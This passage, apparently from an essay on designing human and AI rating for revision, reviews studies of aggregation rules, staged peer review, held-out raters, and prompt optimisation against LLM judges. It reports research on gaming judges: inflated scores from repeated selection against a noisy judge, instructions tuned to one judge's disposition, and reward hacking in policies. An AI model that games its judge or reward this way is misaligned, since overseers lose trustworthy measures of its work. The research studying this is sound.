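A lower-confidence score, such as the uncertainty-weighted rule above, subtracts points when raters disagree. This helps when high scores tend to come from one rater's error, as they did with Coste and colleagues' noisy labels. Two other studies found little evidence of a benefit. Eisenstein and colleagues saw only small differences between most rules, and the plain mean was the best or close to it. Afrin and Shihab compared six rules on 120 mathematics problems, using five judges to choose among 32 answers to each problem from a very weak model. No rule chose correct answers significantly more often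 than the plain mean. The mean chose a correct answer for 10% of the problems, although 37% had at least one correct answer among the 32. The panel of five chose a correct answer only 2.8 percentage points more often than single judges did, but it overstated the quality of its choices much less.

### Many cheap readings or a few careful ones

Most of these designs are limited by people's time. In November 2026, Arbuzov and colleagues used their simulation of NeurIPS to compare ways of using that time. They assumed that a full review takes two hours and looked at papers that rank between the top 3% and the top 10% on shared quality. A conference that accepts a quarter of submissions should accept all of these papers.

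| Design | Expert hours per submission | Chance that such a paper gets in |
|---|---|---|
| Three full reviews, as now | 6 | 74% |
| Eight full reviews | 16 | 90% |
| Staged review | 3.4 | 95.5% |

In the staged design, an AI check first rejects a fifth of the submissions for poor writing or basic errors. People who submitted other papers then rank short summaries in sets of ten. Each paper is ranked by 20 people, who spend about six minutes on each summary. Only the top 300 of every 1,000 submissions receive three full reviews. Some conferences have instead limited who may submit, but this did little in the simulation. ICLR's rule for new authors saved about 4% of reviewing hours and did not improve selection.

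The staged design does so well largely because the researchers assumed that ranking a summary is as informative as a full review. On that assumption, twenty rankings have a combined reliability of 0.89, compared with 0.55 for three full reviews, and take a third of the time. Nobody has measured whether a six-minute reading is that informative, although the researchers report that the design still performs better even if their assumptions are substantially wrong. The simulation also counts any taste that all readers share as quality. This is a bigger problem for summaries than for full reviews, because a weak paper can have an impressive summary.

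### A held-out rater, used once

A held-out rater who reads only the final version cannot have influenced it, so her score is an unbiased but noisy estimate of what similar raters would think. In the original best-of-16 example, the expected gain in a held-out rater's score is 0.53, but her score for any one report will typically miss that by nearly a standard deviation. Over 100 reports, the error in the average is only about 0.1, so held-out raters are much better at testing a method of revision than at testing a single report.

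A held-out judge stops being held out if the assistant shows her every draft, even if she gives no comments. If the assistant keeps the draft she scores highest, the optimizer's curse applies again. With ten equally good drafts and independent errors, that score will be on average 1.5 standard deviations of error too high. If she explains her scores, the assistant can also learn her taste. Afrin and Shihab's mathematical limits on how far selection can mislead allow the search to respond to earlier scores, but they require the panel's errors on each new draft to average zero and stay within their usual spread, whatever the search has already learned. An author who has learned what a rater likes breaks that condition.

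*Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (Lumer, Sen and colleagues, 2026) measures how quickly this happens. An optimiser rewrote an AI research agent's instructions six times and kept the version that scored best on 24 validation tasks, which it had not used to write the instructions. The agent's score rose by 0.20 on those tasks, from 0.67 to 0.87, but by 0.08 on 500 new tasks about other topics. Choosing among seven versions, including the original, by their scores on the same 24 tasks was enough to make the gain look two and a half times as large.

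The researchers attribute the difference to repeated selection on a small set with a noisy judge, not to memorisation. Memorised answers to training questions made up nearly half of the winning instructions but earned nothing, even on the questions they came from. The real gain remained when a judge from another model family did the scoring. Scoring everything three times and averaging did not make the gains transfer better. Detailed feedback on each criterion mattered far more, and when the optimiser received only a single overall score, the agent did worse on new tasks than before.

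*Exploiting LLM-as-a-Judge Disposition on Free Text Legal QA via Prompt Optimization* (Elganayni, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether improvements made with one AI judge's feedback carry over to another judge, in both directions. Four language models answered questions from Swiss law exams. Over six rounds, each model rewrote its own instructions using feedback from one judge, either the lenient Qwen3-32B or the stricter DeepSeek-V3. Both judges then marked answers to 2,541 new questions. The table gives the improvement in points out of 100.

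| Model answering | Guided by lenient judge, marked by lenient | Guided by lenient judge, marked by strict | Guided by strict judge, marked by strict | Guided by strict judge, marked by lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 5.5 | 7.2 | 3.4 | 2.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 4.2 | 3.5 | 2.8 | 1.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 6.5 | 3.9 | 4.7 | 3.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 6.7 | 12.1 | 6.0 | 5.8 |
| Average | 5.7 | 6.7 | 4.2 | 3.1 |

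When the strict judge guided revision, about three-quarters of the gain it reported also appeared in the lenient judge's scores. When the lenient judge guided revision, the held-out strict judge reported a larger gain than the lenient one did, which may partly reflect how the two use the scale. In three of the four cases, the strict judge gave higher marks to answers developed with the lenient judge's feedback than to those developed with its own.

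Elganayni and colleagues attribute this to the kind of advice each judge gave. The lenient judge's feedback led to general instructions, such as a flexible structure for any legal answer. The strict judge's feedback led to narrow prohibitions, some about particular articles of Swiss law that came up during revision. Such rules would help little on other questions, whichever judge marked them, so the judges differ in more than taste. The researchers also tried guiding Qwen3-32B with an ensemble of three judges, and its score rose by only 0.8 points. The resulting instructions raised the lenient judge's marks by 1.0 and lowered the strict judge's by 0.8.

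Each combination had only one run, so the exact figures could easily change. No lawyer marked the answers either, and a weakness shared by both judges would look like perfect transfer. For example, Eisenstein and colleagues found less reward hacking in their policies when they checked with a large reward model trained on the same preferences as the ensembles than with a general language model that had never seen those preferences. A held-out rater should therefore differ from the guiding rater in the ways that might matter. For an AI-guided report, a person who checks the figures is a better choice than a model from another company.

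### What disagreement can signal

Raters may disagree because of noise, because the task is unclear, or because they want different things. Asking the same raters again identifies noise, since they won't reliably repeat an opinion that was only noise. Clarifying the instructions shows how much of the disagreement came from an unclear task. Feng and colleagues had AI judges write down their criteria once for each question and apply them to every pair of answers, which reduced contradictions by 16%. If raters still disagree, they probably have different values or different knowledge, and adding more raters will only measure the disagreement more precisely.

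When the judges on a panel disagree, their majority verdict is more likely to be wrong. In Kohli's first task, the majority was right on 91% of the items on which all nine judges agreed, but on only 63% of the others. A developer with little money for human checking could therefore start with the split votes, though this would miss the 9% of unanimous verdicts that were wrong. Disagreement among AI judges is also a poor predictor of disagreement among people. For Kohli's judges, the correlation between the two was only 0.30.

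Averaging can hide a conflict between readers. Suppose a clinic shortens a leaflet to one page by using smaller type. Eight of ten readers like it slightly better and raise their score by 1 point, while two with poor eyesight can no longer read it and lower theirs by 3. The average rises by 0.2, so an assistant revising for the average score will keep the small type. A hundred readers in the same proportions would give the same result. The worst-case rule would reject the change, but it would also let one eccentric reader block any change. Statistics cannot settle which rule to use, because that depends on how much the clinic thinks it owes the two readers.

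Some methods keep the separate opinions instead of averaging them straight away. In jury learning, a model predicts how each individual annotator would label an item, and the developer decides whose predicted votes count. For the leaflet, the clinic could require several jurors with poor eyesight. Distributional preference models predict a range of scores for each answer instead of a single number, which distinguishes a text that everybody finds acceptable from one that most people like and a few find useless. Both methods need enough data from the minority to predict its opinions, and the clinic must still choose between the groups.

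### The case for one rater

Relying on one rater has advantages during revision. Her severity cancels out when she compares her scores for two drafts. She can also weigh clarity against completeness consistently, whereas a panel may ask for first one and then the other. If past results identify the most accurate rater, Kohli's figures suggest that adding less accurate raters may make the verdicts worse.

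Accountability is another reason to have a single decider, and it underlies Frey's proposal that journal editors alone should decide what to publish. A single decider has to defend the decision, whereas after a majority vote nobody has to explain how nine sets of reasons add up to a yes. This argument is about who should bear responsibility. Accountability doesn't make the decider's taste any more widely shared, and a good decider may still want advice before deciding.

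Adding raters also takes more reading time. The graduate researchers in Feng and colleagues' study needed 10 minutes to compare two similar answers. If a report takes two hours to read carefully, five raters who read all six drafts need 60 hours in total, while one guiding rater who reads every draft and one held-out rater who reads only the last need 14. The two-rater arrangement gives less protection against individual taste during revision, but it includes an independent opinion of the result, which the panel of five does not.

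Sometimes the goal is to satisfy one person's taste, as when someone commissions a speech for her own wedding or an editor sets a magazine's style. The reviewer's taste is then part of quality, and the remaining risks are that her judgment varies from day to day (occasion noise) and that she hasn't checked the facts. The bride would learn more about whether the speech suits her by rereading it on another day than by asking a held-out rater.
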